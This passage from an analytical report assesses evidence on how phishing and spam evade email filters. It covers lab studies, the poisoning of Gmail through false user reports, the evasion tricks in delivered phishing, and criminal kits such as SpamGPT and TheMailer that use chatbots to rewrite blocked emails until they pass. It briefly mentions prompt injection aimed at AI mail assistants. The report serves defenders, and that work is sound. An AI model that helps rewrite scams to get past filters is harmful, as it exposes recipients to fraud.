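Rewriting with examples got about ten times as many phishing emails past Gmail, though Gmail still caught four out of five. In the second collection, with 400 phishing emails about financial scams, examples worked only slightly better than instructions. Gmail missed 4 of the originals, 49 of the emails rewritten from instructions and 51 of those rewritten with examples.

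The study doesn't describe the reputation of the accounts or servers that sent the mail. If they were the same for every version, the increase probably comes from the new wording. But if the researchers used a more trusted account for the rewritten emails, or if Gmail changed between the tests, part of the increase has another cause. The original emails came from public collections, and Gmail may have recognised some of them. A lightly reworded copy could then pass because it was unfamiliar, even if it was no more convincing. The researchers didn't use Gmail's verdicts to guide the rewriting, so the test doesn't show what repeated probing would have added.

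No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this comparison on a major mail service with a controlled sender. The newer experiments mostly measure how often people click. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), with 101 participants, 54% clicked a link in personalised emails written entirely by AI, the same share as for emails written by human experts. In a control group that received ordinary scam emails, 12% clicked.

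In a larger experiment, researchers sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the technical university in Braunschweig, Germany, according to Fame Systems (2026). Phishing Tackle, a company that writes about phishing, gives click rates of 4.1% for generic emails written by people, 3.7% for generic emails written by a language model and 10.0% for automatically personalised emails. Emails that people personalised for 100 recipients had a click rate of 24.2%.

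For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, 108 older Americans agreed to receive emails written by chatbots, and about 11% clicked. These volunteers may have behaved differently from people who don't know they are being tested. All three experiments help show whether AI-written phishing still persuades readers, but click rates don't measure how many messages a filter would have stopped.

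Sender reputation probably matters a good deal in practice. AegisAI's *AI Email Attacks Grew 5x in 2025*, a press release from an email security vendor, says that 72.6% of successful AI-written attacks passed email authentication and that attackers used stolen accounts with an established record. If so, some of these messages may have reached the inbox because of who appeared to send them. A fair test would send the old and new wording from matched accounts, in random order and over the same period.

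### How much access mattered

The table compares these cases with the earlier Gmail test by Xu and colleagues.

| Product | What the researchers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's phishing filter | A local copy, including its weights | 100 of 100 pages passed |
| Cylance's malware detector | A local copy | 50% to about 90% of malware passed |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | Scores in mail headers | A substitute model, with no published success rate |
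| Google's Cloud Prediction API | Verdicts on 1,000 queries | 97% to 100% of inputs passed, but they didn't have to be harmful |
| Bitdefender's TrafficLight | Pages altered to fool Chrome's filter | 0 to 26 of 32 pages passed, depending on how the researchers had altered them |
| Gmail, malicious PDFs | Files that had evaded another detector, then further changes | 179 of 380 passed |
| Gmail, rewritten phishing | No feedback from the filter | 117 of 600 passed |

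Working attacks had the highest success rates when researchers ran them against local copies of the classifiers. These results are good evidence that commercial classifiers make errors that are easy to exploit, but weaker evidence that persistent probing is dangerous, because the researchers didn't need to send the vendor any queries. The earlier tests that relied on verdicts had mixed results. Debenedetti and colleagues evaded a commercial nudity detector, but pass-or-fail feedback alone did not help Yuan and colleagues' AI agents improve against complete security products.

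An attack that fools one classifier can still fail if a second layer detects it. PromptRiskDB describes a case where altered phishing pages got past a model that looked for visual imitations of known brands, but other parts of the same system identified them. Chrome's filter lacked this protection in 2016 because its servers examined only the pages that its local classifier selected.

Vendors can stop revealing scores fairly easily, as Proofpoint's advice shows. Protecting a classifier that runs on the attacker's own computer is harder. Liang and colleagues considered hiding the code better, but expected a determined attacker to recover enough of the model anyway. Running the whole classifier on the vendor's servers would keep attackers from examining its code, but the browser might then have to send the vendor information about every page a user visits.

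## What has been observed of real attackers

Researchers who test a filter know what they sent and what got through, but nobody has such complete data on criminals. The evidence about them comes from attacks that mail providers and security companies have seen, advertisements for criminal tools, incident reports, and surveys of people who build or protect machine-learning systems.

Each source has limits. Providers see attacks at very large scale but can count only the ones they notice. An advertisement shows what a seller thinks customers want, but the promised feature may work badly or not exist. An incident report can establish that an attack happened, but not how common such attacks are, because unnoticed attacks go unreported. Surveys show what companies know and worry about, which may have little to do with what attackers are doing.

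Many of the reports also come from companies that sell protection. Varonis's *SpamGPT*, a post about a phishing tool, recommends AI-powered email security and then invites readers to book a demonstration of the company's product. Varonis's observations may still be accurate, but a vendor has little reason to publish evidence that existing defences work well.

### False reports to Gmail

Spammers were still sending false "not spam" reports several years after Ramachandran and colleagues described the practice. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

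If Gmail trained on enough false reports, it would start to treat the words, links and senders in the reported spam as legitimate. Bursztein doesn't say how many reports the groups sent or whether any attempt changed what Gmail delivered, so his account is good evidence that spammers try to poison a major filter, but not that they succeed. The count also leaves out any attempt that Google missed, and a slow campaign from many accounts would be harder to tell apart from users' honest mistakes.

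Bursztein recommends running each retrained classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and comparing their results before replacing the old one. He also recommends keeping a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly. These checks test the whole classifier once, so they should take much less computation than Nelson and colleagues' method, which tested the effect of every training message. They would probably catch widespread damage but could miss poisoning that helps only one planned campaign, since the collection would contain no messages from that campaign.

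Spammers also evaded Gmail's filter without manipulating its training. One noticed that Gmail did not display certain repeated parts of a message, and carried out a good-word attack by filling a hidden part with the names of reputable domains. This required understanding how Gmail displayed mail, but not measuring the classifier's weights.

### Malicious mail that reached employees

Attacks that get past filters are more informative than those that are blocked, but companies rarely let outsiders study them. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, is an exception. It examines 5,181 malicious messages from January to October 2024 that had passed every automated defence at five companies, mostly in the travel business. Employees had reported the messages as suspicious, and experts had confirmed that they were malicious.

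The five companies received more than 60 million emails a month, and their filters removed 17% of them. Employees reported about 500 delivered messages that turned out to be malicious, or roughly one in every 100,000 delivered. The true number must be higher, because employees don't recognise or report every malicious message.

Of the 5,181 messages, 49.6% contained no link or other web content. Most of these were attempts to start a conversation, such as a fake notice from a supplier's billing department that a payment was overdue. The sender may not need any technical trick, because there is no web page or file for the filter to check. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that 18% of malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational attacks. The two figures come from different companies and years, but the gap is what one would expect if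 conversational fraud is harder for filters to stop than links.

Another 1,551 messages (29.9%) led to a working page with a fake login form. Boulila and colleagues looked for evasion techniques in the messages and on the pages.

| Technique | Messages |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare Turnstile, a free check that keeps automated visitors off a page | 943 of 1,267 that aimed to steal login details (74.4%) |
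| Google reCAPTCHA, a similar check | 314 of 1,267 (24.8%) |
| Many blank lines and long random text after the request | at least 270 |
| A slight colour shift across the whole page | 103 |
| A one-time password that the visitor had to enter first | 47 |
| A QR code that phones could read but some filters could not | 35 |

The two most common techniques keep the filter from seeing the phishing page. The link leads to a test designed to stop bots, so a person can get through to the fake login form but a security scanner can't. A more accurate page classifier wouldn't help, because it would never receive the page. The random text in some messages is closer to the attacks in the laboratory experiments, since it dilutes the suspicious words. It appeared in about 5% of the messages if the count covers all 5,181, and in about 17% if it covers only those with working pages.

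The faulty QR codes exploited a difference between how phones and mail filters read them. When the researchers tested these codes on three leading commercial products in April 2024, two let the messages through. Both vendors later fixed the flaw.

The attackers had also prepared for reputation checks. Every reported message passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Filters often distrust new domains, and the median phishing message arrived about 24 days after the domain it linked to was registered. An attacker can learn to wait by reading public descriptions of how filters work, without sending any queries. Most of the campaigns were small, and the median domain appeared in only one reported message.

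Boulila and colleagues could not determine which technique got a given message through, because they had no access to the filters' inner workings. They also had no comparable data on blocked messages. If three-quarters of the blocked phishing pages also used Turnstile, its presence in three-quarters of the successful ones would not be evidence that it helps pages evade filters.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

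*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument that real attackers use simple methods. A gradient measures how much each small change to an input would alter a classifier's score. An attacker who knows a neural network's inner workings can calculate the gradient and use it to find the most effective changes, which is how many laboratory attacks work.

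Apruzzese and colleagues looked for signs of such attacks in the records of a security company whose detector compares pictures of web pages with the sites of well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and could not confidently classify 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion.

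Of the 100 pages, 25 showed the company's name in a changed style, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 had cropped images, 16 had no company name, 13 had no logo and 12 had a different logo. Some pages combined several of these changes. Anyone with an image editor could make them, and phishers have used similar tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in pictures. The researchers found nothing that looked like the result of a gradient calculation.

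The 100 pages were about 2% of those examined, but evasion may be more common than this suggests, because the researchers saw only pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently. If an attack had worked completely, the detector would have confidently classified the page as harmless and no analyst would have seen it, so the most successful attacks may be missing from the sample.

A page's appearance also doesn't prove how the attacker made it. A blurred logo may be the result of careful testing, a lucky guess or a bad copy. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they would have to ask the attacker to be sure, and *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), a later study that reused the 100 pages, repeats the point.

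In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. Some pages fooled most of the participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others as phishing. Simple changes that help a page evade a detector can therefore sometimes make it much less likely to fool people.

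Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, also describe how Facebook fights spam. It checks each action in four stages:

1. Is a script or bot performing it?
2. Is the account fake or stolen?
3. Does the account behave like a normal user's, for example in how fast it acts?
4. Is the content itself prohibited?

Most laboratory attacks deal only with the last stage. A program that posts hundreds of variants in a short time would first have to get past the check for automation. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which stage caught them, and Facebook may respond to the same post with a ban, a test for bots or no immediate action. These responses are much less useful to an attacker than the clear verdicts assumed in theoretical work on how many queries an attack needs. This account comes from Facebook and includes no figures on how often spam gets through all four stages.

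### How much spam AI writes

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to measure how much malicious email is written by AI. They trained detectors to recognise AI-written text and ran them on emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were almost certainly written by people, so the researchers counted any that a detector labelled as AI-written as false positives. This gave them a false positive rate to use in judging the later results.

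By April 2025, AI was writing 51% of spam, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The share was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. Both shares had risen steadily since ChatGPT's release, so they are probably higher now. The data come from one vendor, and most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken.

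The study used emails that Barracuda had already detected, so it can't show whether AI-written spam gets past filters more often, even if AI wrote a large share of the spam. Barracuda thinks the formal, error-free language of AI-written spam probably helps it get past filters. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Wei Hao, the study's lead author, said that attackers mainly used AI to evade filters and reduce errors. In a statement from Columbia Engineering, he said that they mainly used it to improve the quality of their emails and had not changed their strategies.

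As an example with invented pass rates, suppose that AI wrote 51 of every 100 blocked spam messages. If filters pass 1% of all spam, whoever wrote it, AI also wrote 51% of the spam that gets through. If they pass 2% of AI-written spam and 1% of the rest, AI wrote about 68% of the spam that gets through. The AI share of blocked spam is the same in both cases, so researchers would also need a sample of delivered spam to tell them apart.

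Barracuda also says that attackers appear to use AI to test which wording works best. Its evidence is two spam messages that look like reworded versions of each other. But senders may vary their wording simply to stop a filter from recognising copies. It would be evidence of testing if a sender tried several versions and then sent far more of the one that got through.

The study also found that AI-written emails were neither more nor less urgent in tone than those written by people, which suggests that attackers were doing little systematic optimisation up to April 2025. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, AI agents caught urgent messages more often. If many spammers had been running similar searches against filters that react to urgency, the tone of their emails should have changed. This evidence is only indirect, because ordinary filters may treat urgent messages differently from the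 AI agents.

### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported blocking a phishing campaign that aimed to steal login details and had probably used AI-written code to disguise its contents. The case is evidence that attackers were using AI to evade detection, and that AI-written disguises can fail. But security companies can most easily describe the attacks they catch, so this case is weak evidence of how many similar campaigns succeeded.

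In the largest recent campaign, senders used a much simpler trick, putting invisible characters inside financial words. The words looked normal to a person but were broken into fragments in the raw text that filters read, according to The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026). The senders sent up to 2.37 million emails per weekday, though far fewer may have been delivered. A filter can remove invisible characters before it classifies a message, which is easier than correcting misspellings because it doesn't require guessing what the sender meant.

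Other attackers vary their messages. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reported that the security company Huntress saw a 1,380% increase in device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 compared with the second half of 2025. In this kind of attack, the victim enters a code on a genuine login page, which gives the attacker's device access to the account. No two messages were identical across hundreds of incidents. Huntress took this as a sign that attackers had used AI to personalise them, but template software can also produce messages that all differ.

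Malicious files vary in the same way. Help Net Security reports that files often look new to security software even when they do the same thing, which makes lists of known malicious files less useful. Attackers need no feedback from a filter to vary their messages or files, and making every message different can defeat a defence that looks for exact copies.

Independent testers found that phishing in the third quarter of 2026 was hard to block because of its senders and links, not its wording. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, tested ten commercial email security products and one open-source filter for the trade publication Virus Bulletin. The difficult messages combined familiar pretexts, such as an invoice or an expiring antivirus subscription, with plausible senders and links that looked harmless to a scanner. The danger appeared only after a redirect,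 a browser check or an unusually written web address. Boulila and colleagues saw much the same in 2024. The published results may make the industry look better than it is, because half of the participating vendors kept theirs private.

There is much less evidence on text aimed at AI mail assistants. Microsoft's decision to treat hidden instructions as phishing suggests that it considers the threat real, but doesn't show how many attacks have occurred. The emails in the *LLMail-Inject* contest came from people invited to attack, so they aren't evidence of what real attackers do.

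### Tools that test and rewrite messages

Criminals could pay others to test their attacks long before language models existed. In 2018, Bursztein described an "explosion" of underground services, including some that ran malicious files through all the common antivirus programs and others that disguised files automatically and guaranteed the result. Newer tools do something similar for email.

SpamGPT became known when Varonis found it advertised on a Russian-language hacking forum, according to Information Age. The price started at US$5,000. The software looks like a professional email marketing service and has an AI assistant that writes and improves phishing messages. According to TechRadar, it also sends test messages and reports whether they reached the inbox or the spam folder. Varonis explains that it checks this by logging into mail accounts the attacker controls.

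Varonis published pictures of the inbox check and other parts of the interface, which makes it more likely that these functions exist. The pictures can't show how often the AI assistant's changes get a blocked message delivered.

The email security company Abnormal AI examined a kit called InboxPrime AI, which writes phishing emails and checks them before sending to improve the chance of delivery. The company's evidence includes logs of the kit switching between proxy servers, which hide where a connection comes from, and changing the displayed sender name on a series of Gmail accounts. The kit sends mail through Gmail's own web pages, so its messages come from real Gmail accounts and benefit from Google's reputation. The logs are better evidence than an advertisement, but they show how the kit disguises the sender, not whether its check before sending predicts what a real filter will do.

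TheMailer, a $6,000 program that came to light in November 2026, appears to fully automate the evasion of spam filters. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, it tests scam emails against the filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they reach the inbox. It works with six chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT, and removes patterns that make text look machine-written. Buyers run it on their own computers, so its maker can't easily be forced to shut it down for everyone.

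The phrase "until they reach the inbox" describes the program's purpose, not its success rate. The article credits Varonis's research team, but its summary doesn't separate what Varonis tested directly from what the seller advertised. To judge TheMailer, we would need to know which filters it was tested on, how many versions it sent for each one that got through, how many accounts it lost, and whether the final message also reached other people's inboxes. The persistence calculation suggests that endless rewriting is worthwhile only while the attacker loses very little with each failure.

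The design is still plausible because Tan and colleagues used a similar loop successfully against several AI agents, though their tests lacked the other defences of a working mail system.

Criminal software may also lack some of its advertised features. Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026) describes a phishing kit advertised with more than 40 imitation websites, automatic domain registration and an AI assistant, among many other features. SecurityWeek's *New Bluekit Phishing Kit Features AI Assistant* notes that the kit was still under development. Buyers of criminal software have particular reason to be wary. Boulila and colleagues cite a 2008 study which found that free phishing kits contained hidden code that sent the stolen data to the kits' makers, and a 2022 study that confirmed this more generally.

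Still, one effective kit can spread a technique widely. Boulila and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,871 phishing kits, 90% of which shared at least 90% of their code with others. If a rewriting tool worked, its methods would probably soon spread beyond a few skilled buyers.

### Incident reports and surveys

Public records contain few reports of attacks on classifiers. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The research company Gartner had predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or inputs designed to fool a model. The database contains no evidence of a share close to that.

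Incident reports can miss attacks on classifiers, because a company that loses money to a phishing email will usually report fraud rather than a classifier error. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) point out in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* that attacks on machine learning are also hard to detect, so reports may understate their number. They list several known cases. In one, attackers poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, so that it labelled harmless files as malware. In another, criminals fooled a face recognition system to impersonate people to a financial service.

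Surveys help explain why companies report so little. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies about attacks on machine learning. According to a summary by Apruzzese and colleagues, most participants did not know how to respond to such attacks and worried mainly about poisoning. Most of the organisations also had no tools to protect their systems. When Grosse and colleagues later surveyed practitioners about defences, the general reaction was "Why do so?"

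Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing website. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none said they monitored their models for attacks. Several thought of security and machine learning as completely separate fields. People who don't look for attacks are unlikely to notice them, so a lack of reports from them is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

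It is even weaker evidence about spam filters, because the participants worked on tasks such as forecasting sales, valuing property and transcribing calls, and none of the projects they described was a spam, phishing or malware filter. Makers of security products expect attacks every day, as Bursztein's account of Gmail shows. All these surveys also predate the AI phishing tools of 2025 and 2026.

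### Simple tricks and automated search

Apruzzese and colleagues explain attackers' choices by cost, arguing that a criminal who can get past a filter by blurring a logo has no reason to pay for a more sophisticated attack. They quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said in 2022 that many common attacks already got past detectors, so he saw little reason to prioritize adversarial examples. Most of the later evidence fits this explanation. Attackers can use bot checks, domains left to age before use, and invisible characters without knowing a classifier's weights.

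The claim about gradients has also held up. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. However, it relies on the earlier work of Apruzzese and others rather than a new search for cases.

Attackers can probe a filter without computing gradients. SpamGPT's inbox check needs only the folder a message landed in, and the underground antivirus tests that Bursztein described needed only a list of verdicts. Attackers who avoid the mathematics of laboratory attacks may therefore still test repeatedly. Many of their simple tricks, such as blurring a logo, may have come from trial and error, since phishers have to find out which tricks work.

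A 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed shows how automation changes the human effort and number of queries an attack takes. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors, whose scores they could see, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winners, two experts, used only 320 queries but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. One person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, apparently with an automated method that required little human effort.

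The automated attack used about 30 times as many queries as the winning one, but it may have taken the least working time of all. Which is better for a criminal depends on whether queries or experts are harder to get. Criminals can lose accounts when their queries are flagged, but they can buy more. Bursztein attributes much of the trade in accounts to limits on how much each one can send.

Berlin also argued that the expensive part of such an attack was building a tool that could produce many different attacks with no recognisable common feature. Language models now do much of that work, and the sellers of SpamGPT and TheMailer ask $5,000 to $6,000 for tools that do the rest. If these tools work as advertised, the main economic reason for criminals to keep to simple tricks has weakened since 2022.

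Even a small improvement would be worth that price to a large sender. At 2.37 million emails a day, raising the share delivered from a hypothetical 1% to 1.1% would put another 2,370 messages in inboxes every day. But a campaign of that size gives filters millions of examples to learn from, and users can report every message that arrives. The phishing that got past the five companies in 2024 mostly came in very small campaigns, which give filters few examples. Attackers had to prepare those campaigns with some care, and cheap automatic rewriting could let them run many more.
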